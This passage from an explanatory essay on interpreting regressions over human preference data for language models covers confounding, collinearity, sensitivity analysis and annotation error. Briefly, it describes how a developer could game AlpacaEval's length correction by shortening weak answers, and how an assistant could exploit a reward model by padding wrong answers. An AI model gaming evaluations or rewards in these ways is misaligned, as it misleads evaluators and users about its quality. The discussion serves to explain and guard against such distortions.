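They report each effect as a change in win rate at equal length. The change compares pairs where one response has the feature with pairs where its rival does, so it is about twice the distance from an even contest. An effect of −31 points means that a response with the feature wins about 34.5% of the time, not 19%. The last column of this table makes that conversion:

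| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change (points) | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold | +19 | 59.5% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 34.5% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose, not lists | −48 | 26% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 33% |
| HH-RLHF | Is uncertain or deflects the question | −14 | 43% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 43% |
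| PRISM | Informs in several sentences, not a refusal or brief reply | +44 | 72% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 43% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 53.5% |

Some preferences reverse between datasets. Responses with flippant jokes tend to win on Reddit and Arena but lose in HH-RLHF. Refusals tend to lose on Arena, but HH-RLHF raters prefer responses that avoid violent or illegal requests. When Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, they found mostly requests for sexual or otherwise toxic content, where one model complied and the other declined. The −31 points therefore reflect what those users wanted from such requests, and may not apply to refusals of harmless questions.

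People can disagree even within one dataset. Community Alignment raters strongly preferred lists to prose on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred prose.

The effect of sustainability shows how a correctly named feature can mislead. Raters tended to reject answers that raised sustainability, probably because those answers missed the point rather than because the raters disliked environmental concern. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically left or centre. In the pairs they judged, someone who wanted an elegant outfit for a formal event was advised to rent or buy second-hand, and a beginner building a website got advice about renewable energy. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalise sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

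Movva and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns from the refusal pairs. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss of overall performance. Guessing would score 25% on the safety test.

### How much the discovered features explain

Movva and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the features predicted preferences. Given one random pair where A won and another where A lost, AUC is the chance that the formula gives A a higher probability of winning in the first pair. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1. Averaged over five datasets, the discovered features reached 0.672, while a reward model with access to the full text reached 0.766. The features therefore captured roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

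The average combines very different results across datasets. The features captured 93% of the reward model's improvement on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the short list of features for HH-RLHF leaves out most of what a reward model can learn from those labels.

Movva and colleagues also compared the features with explanations that some Community Alignment raters had written for their choices. A language model judged that at least one of the pair's four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. This suggests that the features often describe things raters notice. The comparison doesn't confirm the direction of any weight, because a match counted even if the rater liked something that the regression associated with losing.

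### Preferences that a dataset cannot measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed ones. The measurable preferences are the ways paired responses differ, which researchers can find without labels. The expressed preferences are the differences that predict which response people chose.

Regression can't estimate a weight for a feature that never differs within a pair. If both responses always contain a greeting, the difference is 0 in every row. Multiplying it by any weight w gives 0, so every value of w fits the labels equally well. Methods that penalise large weights, such as Lasso, will set the weight to zero, which a reader could mistake for evidence that people don't care about greetings.

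Features that rarely differ within a pair pose a milder form of the same problem. If only one pair in a hundred differs in some feature, only 100 comparisons in a dataset of 10,000 help estimate its weight. The estimate is no more precise than one from an experiment with 100 pairs.

How developers generate the responses therefore limits what they can learn from raters. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction for starting conversations about values. PRISM took its responses from 21 models, which often differed in whether they would engage with a topic like abortion at all. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with deliberately diverse values, so the responses differed more in substance, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. Movva and colleagues suggest checking that responses differ in the intended ways before paying anyone to label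 the pairs.

The method for finding features can also miss things that matter to raters. Apart from false claims about being able to generate images, none of the features that Movva and colleagues list concerns factual accuracy. This isn't evidence that raters ignore factual errors, because the researchers had removed many of the questions where accuracy matters most. Changing one date also probably alters an embedding very little, and the network has only 32 features to describe every difference, so it is unlikely to use one for errors like that.

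## When can a regression weight be read as a cause?

Arena's weight on length describes which responses people chose, as do the changes in win rate that Movva and colleagues report. The researchers are careful not to claim more. Arena calls its study of tone observational, because answers with a positive tone may just be better. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), which fits regressions to people's and language models' judgments of cited research answers, presents its weights as correlations. Under some conditions, though, a weight equals the average effect of changing a feature.

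### What has to be true

The weight on length equals the average effect of length if the regression includes every confounder, length varies separately from the other features, and the regression's functional form is correct.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove a version of this for preference labels. Their proof assumes that there are no unobserved confounders, that every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing (positivity), and that the features capture everything in the text that affects raters.

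According to *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, a regression can leave out features that affect readers as long as those features are unrelated to the ones it includes. For example, if raters like jokes, but long answers contain jokes no more often than short ones, leaving jokes out does not bias the weight on length.

When the outcome is a choice, leaving a feature out of a regression can shrink another feature's weight even if the two are unrelated. Suppose that being longer adds 1 to an answer's score, that being the only correct answer of the two adds 3, and that the longer answer is the correct one in half of the pairs. The longer answer then wins σ(1 + 3), or 98%, of the pairs where it is correct and σ(1 − 3), or 12%, of the others, for an overall win rate of 55%. A regression without correctness gives length a weight of 0.2, because σ(0.2) is 55%, although the true weight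 is 1. The win rate is still right, since extra length does raise it from 50% to 55%. Win rates are therefore safer than weights for comparing regressions that include different features.

Suppose raters want summaries of about 100 words and stories of about 600. Given answers of 200 and 400 words, they will choose the shorter summary and the longer story. A formula with a single weight on length could average these preferences to nearly zero, although every rater cares about length. Researchers can check for some of these problems by adding terms to the formula. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* tested whether the weight on citing diverse sources depended on the length of the response. The dependence was significant in one of the eight regressions for model judges and in neither of the two for human judgments. This supports the simpler formula for those two features, but not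 for others.

### Leaving out a confounder

Suppose raters score answers out of 100. Being long is worth 2 points and being correct is worth 20. Of the long answers, 80% are correct, compared with 50% of the short ones. A regression on length alone compares two averages:

| Answers | Points from length | Points from correctness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 | 18 |
| Short | 0 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 10 |

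The weight on length comes out as 8, four times the true effect. The extra 6 points are omitted-variable bias. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarise the formula for it as the confounder's "impact times its imbalance":

weight without the confounder = true weight + impact × imbalance = 2 + 20 × 0.3 = 8.

The impact is how much correctness affects the label, and the imbalance is how much more often long answers are correct than short ones. Adding correctness to the regression removes the bias, because the regression then compares long and short answers that are both correct or both wrong. The difference between long and short answers is 2 points in both cases.

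The bias can also reverse a weight's sign. If long answers were correct 30 percentage points less often, the weight would be 2 − 6 = −4, and raters who like length would appear to dislike it. Collecting more ratings would shrink the margin of error but leave the bias unchanged.

Only the imbalance that remains after the regression accounts for its other features biases the weight. Suppose the regression includes relevance, and among equally relevant answers the long ones are correct only 10 percentage points more often. The weight on length then falls to 2 + 20 × 0.1 = 4. Adding features often reduces bias this way, even when none of them is the confounder.

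Adding controls can also increase the bias. Suppose a developer randomly sets an assistant to be brief or detailed, and the assistant also writes more on questions it can answer more accurately. The random setting produces differences in length that are unrelated to correctness. A regression that controls for the setting discards those differences and keeps the ones related to correctness, so the weight moves further from the true effect of 2. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, call this bias amplification.

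### Controlling for too much

Whether to control for a variable depends on how it is connected to the feature and the label. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl draw these connections as arrows from causes to effects. Two such diagrams, described in words, show why the same control can be right in one case and wrong in another.

In one causal diagram, an arrow runs from the assistant's knowledge to the length of its answer, because an assistant that knows more has more to write. Another runs from knowledge to the rating, because the answer is more likely to be right. A third runs from length to the rating, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. Knowledge is a confounder, and controlling for it removes its contribution to the regression weight on length.

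In the other diagram, one arrow runs from length to information, because a longer answer has room for more facts, another runs from information to the rating, and a third again runs directly from length to the rating. Information is now a mediator, so part of the effect of length passes through it. Suppose 100 extra words add 1 point directly and bring two more facts worth 3 points each. Adding those words raises the rating by 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 points, but a regression that controls for the number of facts gives length a weight of 1 point per 100 words.

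The 1 is the effect of length with everything else held fixed, so it predicts what padding an answer would do. The 7 predicts what would happen if a developer let the assistant write more. Someone who wants that second prediction but controls for information will wrongly conclude that longer answers barely help.

The ratings alone cannot show which diagram is correct, because the data would look the same under either one. In the earlier example, long answers were correct 30 percentage points more often. If knowledge makes answers both longer and more accurate, letting the assistant write more will gain 2 points. If the assistant gets more answers right because the extra length gives it room to work through the problem, letting it write more will gain 8 points.

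If a regression controls for information with a text proxy that only partly captures it, such as a count of numbers and names, the weight on length will fall between 1 and 7 and won't be the right answer to either question. Controlling for raters' error marks can also bias the other weights if those marks partly depend on the rater's opinion of the response. Hosking and colleagues found that people marked more factual errors in responses they had other reasons to dislike.

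Sometimes the aim is to remove a mediator's effect. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with a baseline's. The choice of model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the judge's choice. To rank models more fairly, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, predicted the judge's choices from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the difference in length to zero.

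They tested the correction by asking models to be concise or detailed. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The remaining gap may be an effect of length that the regression missed, or the concise answers may really have been worse. The judge was a model, so the percentages don't measure the size of the effect on people.

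### Features that rarely come apart

To separate length from information, a regression relies mostly on pairs in which the longer answer contains less information. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar work out how common such pairs are. If the differences in two features follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, the two features favour different responses in a share

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

of the pairs. That is 50% when the features are unrelated, 30% at a correlation of 0.6 and 14% at 0.9.

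Collinearity is strong correlation between the features in a regression. When two features have correlation ρ, collinearity multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given precision by 1 / (1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.9 requires about five times as many comparisons, and 0.99 requires about 50 times as many.

When two features are strongly positively correlated, overestimating one weight usually means underestimating the other. Suppose length and information have a correlation of 0.9 and true standardised weights of 0.2 each. One half of the dataset might give weights of 0.35 and 0.05, and the other half 0.05 and 0.35. The total is stable because nearly every pair helps to estimate it, but few pairs help to estimate how it divides between the two features. Dropping one feature gives the other a stable weight, but that weight is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.38, nearly twice the true value.

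Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show what this does to a reward model. They took responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and computed the preference labels themselves, giving truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction following three quarters. They then trained reward models on the text and the labels, without the scores. Each training set had 15,000 pairs, but the correlation between the two qualities differed. The table gives the share of unseen pairs that the reward models judged correctly:

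| Correlation in training | Pairs like those in training | Pairs where the two qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar pairs hardly changed, so an ordinary held-out test would have given little warning. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is the realistic one. Because the labels came from a known formula, the decline can't be due to careless or inconsistent raters.

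Developers can also exploit collinearity to cheat a correction for length. Dubois and colleagues point out that a developer could shorten a model's answers to the questions it handles badly. The bad answers would then also be the short ones, so the regression would attribute the losses to shortness and the correction would raise the model's score. To prevent this, they added a small penalty on the length weight.

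*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises the more general concern that AlpacaEval does not check whether a model's answers vary enough in length for the correction to work. If they don't, it suggests prompting the model for shorter or longer answers. This would provide the missing comparisons, which changing the formula cannot do.

### What prompt, rater and model constants leave behind

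Many regressions deal with confounders by adding constants instead of measuring the confounders. Each constant removes only what it holds equal:

| Constant for each | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anything that raises or lowers every answer to the prompt equally | Features that matter more for some prompts than others |
| Rater | A rater's general generosity or strictness | Differences in what raters like |
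| Model | A model's average advantage | Differences among the model's own answers |

Including a constant for each model, as on Arena, doesn't separate the effect of length from that of reasoning quality if a model's longer answers are also its better reasoned ones. If a model opens every answer with a greeting, its constant absorbs the greeting's effect, so that model's answers provide no evidence about greetings.

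Some influences on preference labels are not in the text. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing language models, warns that people may judge faster responses more favourably regardless of their content. Including a constant for each model in the regression accounts for the effect of its average speed, but not for the effect of a delay on a particular question.

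Prompts written by the raters are harder to deal with. Suppose half of an assistant's users are experts, who would rate a technical answer 10 points above a plain one, and half are laypeople, who would rate it 10 points below. The average effect of technical language is zero. But experts' questions produce technical answers more often, so suppose 80% of the pairs with one technical and one plain answer come from experts. A regression with prompt and rater constants would give technical language a weight of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. That weight is wrong for the users as a whole, even though every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, judged by the same person.

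Lin and colleagues note that many language datasets avoid this kind of confounding because researchers assign texts to annotators at random. Experts and laypeople then see similar texts, and the remaining confounders are in the texts themselves. On Arena and in PRISM, however, people judge answers to their own prompts.

### An experiment with raters' aims

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the HH-RLHF dataset to simulate the problem. In one part, raters wrote requests for assistance and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and the labels favour the less harmful response. The simulation treats helpfulness and harmlessness as the aims of two groups of raters, so in the original data a rater's aim determines both the prompts and the labels. An existing extension of the dataset adds artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as which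 response to a harmful prompt is more helpful.

Using these labels, they varied how often the type of prompt matched the rater's aim, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data. They trained three kinds of reward model, each given the rater's aim as an input. As the match rate rose from 50% to 100%, the simplest model's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.1% on matching examples and fell from 60.0% to 54.9%, not much better than guessing, on the others.

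A more elaborate model was trained to discard information that would reveal the rater's aim, so that it could not use the type of prompt as a shortcut. With a 90% match, it scored 58.9% on mismatched examples, compared with 55.9% for the simplest model. With a 100% match, it scored 53.5%, slightly worse than the simplest model. Better modelling therefore helped only when the training data included a few mismatched examples. Training either model also required knowing the raters' aims, which are usually unknown for real raters.

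Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for targeted interventions on this basis. They want developers to generate pairs of responses that differ in a single feature, concentrate on pairs the reward model is unsure about, and balance them across groups of users. This would make controlled perturbation a routine part of data collection. It would break up correlations between features that no regression can separate, though off-target changes would affect these pairs as they affect any other edited responses.

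They also recommend asking raters for short reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) does this for agents that learn from people's choices between two sequences of actions. When several features accompany the preferred sequence, the person's reason indicates which of them mattered. This should work well where people know their reasons, but it is less promising for length and formatting, whose influence they may not notice.

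### Weights that are useful without being causal

Movva and colleagues accept that their features may not cause people's choices, but add that "features need not be causal in order for models to learn them". *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* makes the same point about model judges. This is a good defence of regression for anyone who wants to know what a model might learn from a dataset. But what causes raters' choices, what a reward model will learn and what predicts the next label are separate questions, and they have different answers in the earlier example.

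Length moves raters by 2 points, but what a reward model learns depends on what it can detect. A model that can measure length but cannot recognise correct answers will learn to give long answers about 8 points more, while one that can also recognise correct answers will learn something closer to 2. A regression weight predicts what a reward model will learn only if the regression and the model have similar information. A reward model reads the whole text, whereas Movva and colleagues controlled only for word count. Training a reward model is a more direct test. Movva and colleagues did this for refusals, and changing the labels on those pairs changed what the model learned.

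The regression weight of 8 predicts the next label from length alone better than the causal effect of 2 does, provided that longer answers are still correct more often. That may not last, because a feature can become less predictive once developers start optimising for it, as Dubois and colleagues note. An assistant trained on a reward model that gives 8 points for length can get them by padding wrong answers, even though raters would give those answers only 2 extra points. So a developer who plans to act on a prediction needs to know the causal effect.

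Chen and colleagues draw a similar distinction for what people say about their own preferences. They recommend judging these statements by their intended use, whether that is explaining how people perceive responses, estimating the weights on concrete features, or predicting someone's next choice.

### How strong would a confounder have to be?

Nobody can show that a regression includes every confounder, but sensitivity analysis can estimate how strong a missing one would have to be to erase the result. To erase the 8-point weight on length, the confounder's effect on preference, multiplied by the difference in how often it occurs in long and short answers, would have to equal 8 points. If the missing confounder were correctness, and long answers were correct 40 percentage points more often than short ones, correctness would have to add 20 points.

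Cinelli and Hazlett apply this to a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace that runs from 0 to 1. A critic might object that people in the centre of a village were injured more often and held different views regardless of injury. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to be associated with a score about 0.39 higher to explain the whole difference. So large a gap is hard to believe in small villages whose centres and outskirts were much alike. Asking the critic to defend a specific number is more useful than a general warning about confounders.

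For confounders without natural units, Cinelli and Hazlett propose the robustness value. This is the share of the remaining variation that a confounder would have to explain, both in the feature and in the outcome, to reduce the weight to zero. It can be calculated from an ordinary table of results:

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = t / √df.

Here t is the weight divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of observations minus the number of weights and constants.

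Chen and colleagues' weight of 5.56 on length has a 95% interval from 4.95 to 6.17, so t is about 18. With a constant for each conversation, df is about 22,000, so f is about 0.12 and the robustness value is about 11%. These figures are rough because the formula assumes ordinary standard errors. A confounder that explained 11% of the variation in ratings left unexplained by the constants would be very strong, since all 12 of the study's features together explain only about 8% of it.

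This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the robustness value assumes that the confounder is equally related to length and to ratings. The amount of useful information in an answer is probably related to length much more closely. If useful information and length had a correlation of 0.5 after accounting for the other features, useful information would have to explain only about 4% of the remaining variation in ratings to erase the weight on length. That seems quite possible, because the study's measure of informativeness is a crude text proxy. But if writing more is what makes longer answers more informative, attributing the effect of that information to length would not be an error for someone who wants to know what happens when an assistant writes more.

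Researchers can also compare a missing confounder with features they have measured, a practice that *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) calls benchmarking. They might ask how much the weight on length would change if the confounder were as strong as relevance. In *sensemakr*, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn that using the measured feature's own strength as the confounder's can understate the bias, and they give formulas that avoid this.

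Lin and colleagues adapted the robustness value to the effects of language. In tests with known effects, estimates with higher values tended to be more accurate. The method still depends on a judgment about which confounders are plausible, and these include features in the regression that annotators recorded badly.

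## How reliable are the feature annotations, and what do their errors do?

A regression that controls for correctness compares answers with the same correctness annotation. If the annotations are wrong, the answers may still differ in correctness, and the regression can attribute the effect of that difference on preference labels to other features. The size of this error depends on who or what annotated the features and on the kinds of mistakes they made.

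### People, language models and rules

Rules are the most repeatable source of annotations. A program that counts words gives the same count every time, and the meaning of the count is clear. Rules work less well for anything people can phrase in many ways. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers in comments left by PRISM participants, and an independent coder then read 222 of the comments. About three quarters of the requests the rules flagged were genuine, but the rules found only about a fifth of the genuine requests. They missed many indirect ones, such as a request for more examples.

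A person would probably have recognised those requests. But human annotation is slow and expensive, and things other than the feature can affect what annotators record. For example, crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in text that was written assertively.

Language models can cheaply apply a written definition to thousands of responses, but their labels can depend heavily on the choice of model and the wording of the definition or prompt. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that such choices shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points on the kinds of text that business researchers study. They warn that when a definition is vague, a model may respond to surface cues such as fluency instead. This is a particular problem in preference research because fluency may itself influence preferences. If a model labels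 fluent answers as "deep", a regression will attribute the effect of fluency to depth.

These differences also change the regression weights. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, had five OpenAI models judge whether financial headlines were good or bad news for a company, using nine prompts with each. They then regressed the company's later share returns on the judgments. The size and even the sign of the coefficients varied with the model and the prompt. The most recent models tested were small versions of GPT-5, so judgments from current models may vary less, but researchers need to check.

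In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) recommend having experts label a subset of the texts and never using that subset to write the prompt. They advise researchers to decide in advance how much agreement with the experts their analysis needs. Their running example scores how specific students' goals are, using a rubric with a sample answer for every score, and four expert annotators reached agreement above 0.85. Where people agree only moderately, it makes little sense to expect a model to match them almost perfectly.

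### What agreement statistics measure

Suppose two annotators check 100 responses for factual errors. Each marks ten, and they have five in common. They agree on the five responses that both marked and the 85 that neither marked, or 90 in total.

Much of that agreement could be luck. Two people who each marked ten responses at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, of them on average. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

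κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles numerical scores and missing annotations. Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues used, estimates chance agreement differently. Here the estimate would be 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, so AC1 would be (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

The same annotations therefore look mediocre on one statistic and very good on the other. For a rare feature, a high AC1 mostly reflects agreement about responses that don't have it. In this example, each annotator marked the feature in only half of the responses that the other marked.

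None of these statistics can show that the annotators recorded the right thing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This annotator may give the same answers every time and agree perfectly with anyone who reads the word the same way, but the annotations measure informativeness. Agreement between language models is even weaker evidence. Ludwig and colleagues point out that different models' labels are likely to be correlated because their training data overlap, so two models may agree because they make the same mistake.

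### Text proxies that miss the quality

PRISM allows a rough check of validity. After each conversation, participants rated how well the response they had preferred performed on seven qualities. Chen and colleagues tested whether those ratings went along with the text proxies they had designed for the same qualities. The table shows how many standard deviations the perceived quality rises when the proxy rises by one, with the study's other features held equal:

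| Perceived quality | Text proxy | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Well written and coherent | Absence of cut-off text, invented dialogue and repetition | 0.09 |
| Covers several viewpoints | Phrases that introduce a viewpoint | 0.08 |
| Factual and informative | Density of numbers and names | 0.01 |
| Helpful and relevant | Similarity to the prompt | 0.01 |
| Safe | Caution phrases | −0.01 |

The proxies for factuality, helpfulness and safety barely tracked perceptions of those qualities. Length had an association of 0.09 with perceived factuality, stronger than the factuality proxy's.

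All the associations are small, partly because people rated only the responses they had preferred and gave most of them high marks. The comparison also relies on people's perceptions, and a long answer that seems factual may be wrong. Chen and colleagues say that judging how well the proxies capture factual correctness would require independent annotators who can't see the ratings.

The check still limits what we can conclude from the rating weights. Similarity to the prompt had the second-largest weight of any feature, but it hardly corresponded to what participants called helpful.

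### How the measure changed a conclusion

The choice of measure also determined whether people seemed to reward the qualities they said they valued. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who rank a quality higher among their priorities also give it more weight when rating responses. They measured each quality in three ways: the text proxy, a combination of all 12 features weighted to predict how participants perceived the quality, and other participants' average perception of the model that wrote the response.

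The match in this table is the average increase in a quality's weight, in rating points, when a person's relative priority for it is one standard deviation higher:

| Measure of the quality | Match | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Fitted combination of features | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Other people's perceptions | 0.85 | 0.23 |

Someone using only text proxies could have concluded that stated priorities are unrelated to what people reward. The gap between the text proxies and other people's perceptions is too large to be chance, but the fitted combinations can't be statistically distinguished from either.

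Chen and colleagues are cautious about why perceptions did so well. Averaging over many people removes much of the random error, which alone would strengthen a match. The averages also describe a model rather than a particular response, and they come only from responses that people had preferred. Models that seemed good at one quality usually seemed good at the others, with an average correlation of 0.92 between qualities, so the match could reflect overall quality.

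Two checks suggest that general quality doesn't fully explain the match. When Chen and colleagues removed what the seven qualities had in common, a match of 0.29 remained. When they paired each priority with perceptions of the wrong quality, the average match was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the right quality in the same kind of analysis.

### Random errors shrink a weight

Suppose an annotated score equals the true score plus an error that is unrelated to anything else. The reliability ratio λ is the share of the variation in the annotated scores that comes from true differences:

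λ = var(true) / (var(true) + var(error)).

If this is the only feature in a linear regression, its estimated weight will on average be the true weight multiplied by the reliability, λ. With a reliability of 0.6, a true weight of 1 is estimated as 0.6 on average, though a single estimate can still exceed the true weight by chance. Collecting more responses doesn't remove this shrinkage, but averaging several independent annotations of each response reduces it. The average of six such annotations, each with a reliability of 0.4, has a reliability of 0.8.

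Preference regressions make the problem worse because they use the difference between two responses' scores. Subtracting removes much of the true variation the responses share, but their error variances add. Suppose single annotations have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, so that 0.2 of the variance is error, and the annotated scores of two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The difference between the scores then has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, of which 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 is error, so its reliability is only 0.6.

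For a feature that is either present or absent, annotation errors shrink its estimated weight by a factor that depends on which mistakes the annotator makes. Suppose 100 of 2,000 responses contain a factual error, and the annotator classifies 95% of both the flawed and the sound responses correctly. The annotator marks 95 of the 100 flawed responses but also wrongly marks 95 of the 1,900 sound ones. Only half of the marked responses contain an error, so the estimated weight is about half the true one, even though the annotator is 95% accurate.

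Missed errors can do less harm than false alarms. If 400 of the 2,000 responses were flawed and an annotator marked only 80 of them, all correctly, then 320 of the 1,920 unmarked responses (17%) would also be flawed, and the weight would shrink by 17%. This assumes that the annotator misses errors at random, which the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study did not.

### A driver that does not exist

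Random error in one feature can also give weight to another feature that has no effect. Suppose raters care about correctness, with a true weight of 1, and don't care about length at all. Longer answers tend to be more correct, with a correlation ρ of 0.5. A program counts the words perfectly, while annotators record correctness with a reliability of 0.6. With both features in a linear regression, the weights come out as

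correctness: λ(1 − ρ²) / (1 − λρ²) = 0.6 × 0.75 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53,

length: ρ(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²) = 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.85 ≈ 0.24.

Length now appears to drive preferences, with nearly half the weight of correctness. Suppose the annotators scored two answers as equally correct. Because their scores are imperfect and longer answers tend to be more correct, the longer answer is probably the more correct of the two. Raters will tend to prefer it for its correctness, but the regression will attribute their preference to length.

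The false weight grows as the annotations get worse:

| Reliability of the correctness scores | Weight on correctness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales to illustrate the problem. On hot days, people buy more ice cream and more people drown in swimming pools, so ice cream sales and drownings are correlated. In their simulated data for 120 days, the correlation was 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to almost nothing. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a correlation of 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions of that analysis, ice cream sales wrongly appeared to be associated with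 drownings independently of temperature.

Larger samples make such mistakes more likely. In the example above, more data would make the estimate settle more firmly on 0.24 instead of 0. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate how often a feature with no effect would appear significant with 30,000 observations, which is about the size of PRISM. With correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, it would happen 25% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With a reliability of 0.4, it would happen 76% of the time. They assume that both features are equally noisy, so these percentages don't apply exactly to a word count.

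Large weights on length are suspect because computers can count words almost perfectly, while people and models judge correctness, usefulness and depth with much more error. Whenever longer answers are also better in those respects, the error shifts weight towards length.

A researcher who knows the reliability can reverse the calculation. Structural equation models, which Westfall and Yarkoni recommend, do this by treating the annotations as imperfect indicators of an unseen true score. But the correction is accurate only if the reliability estimate is. If two annotators share some of their mistakes, the reliability estimated from their agreement might be 0.8 when it is really 0.6. In the example, correcting for 0.8 would give correctness a weight of 0.69 and still leave a weight of 0.15 on length.

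### Errors that depend on the label or another feature

Some annotation errors are not random, and these can push a feature's weight in either direction. Suppose 200 of 1,000 preferred responses and 200 of 1,000 rejected ones contain a mistake, so mistakes evidently make no difference to the raters. Suppose also that the annotators are more critical of responses that give a poor impression, and catch 60% of the mistakes in rejected responses but 30% of those in preferred ones. They would mark 120 rejected responses and 60 preferred ones, so responses with mistakes would appear to lose two thirds of the time.

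Hiding the preference labels from the annotators helps, though they will still form their own impressions. Annotators' mistakes can also depend on another feature of the text. For example, Hosking and colleagues may overestimate the weight of factual errors because crowdworkers marked more errors in hesitant text. If annotators instead find errors most easily in answers that raters like, errors will seem to matter less than they do, or even to help.

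Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records to show how large such distortions can be. A regression estimated whether a new drug made an adverse event more likely, and the true coefficient was 1. Three simulated annotators recorded from the notes whether the event had occurred:

| Annotator's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses 15% of records at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
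| Misses 25% of events with the drug, 1% without it | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of events with the drug, 30% without it | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator produced the smallest bias, and two annotators with almost the same accuracy produced large biases in opposite directions. The annotated variable in this case is the outcome, whereas in most preference regressions it is a feature. Random errors in features and outcomes have different effects, but in both cases the bias can't be inferred from accuracy alone.

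Yang and Wang found the same thing in real data. Human graders' scores of pupils' essays had shown that a literacy programme worked, with an effect of 0.44. When Yang and Wang had eight language models score the essays instead, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model that agreed best with the human graders (a correlation of 0.73) gave a fairly small effect, and the model closest to the original estimate had a correlation of only 0.65, so choosing the annotator with the highest agreement would not have minimised the bias.

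### Correcting weights with expert labels

The general remedy is to have experts annotate a random subsample, measure the errors in the cheap annotations on that subsample, and use them to correct the estimate from the full dataset. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, illustrate this with a simple average. Suppose a language model finds factual errors in 12% of 20,000 responses. Experts then check 500 other responses, drawn at random from the same source. The experts find errors in 18% of these 500, and the model finds errors in 13%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (18% − 13%) = 17%.

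This works however poor the model is, because the subsample reveals its average error. But the checked responses must come from the same population as the rest, and the model must not have been trained on them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train the model and estimate the regression makes the model look too accurate and the margins of error too narrow. Poor annotations could also make the original method less precise than using the experts' labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by relying on the model less when its predictions are worse.

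Design-based supervised learning uses the same principle but lets some responses have a higher chance of being checked, as long as the researcher knows each chance. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write the corrected value for a response as

g + (S / π)(Y − g),

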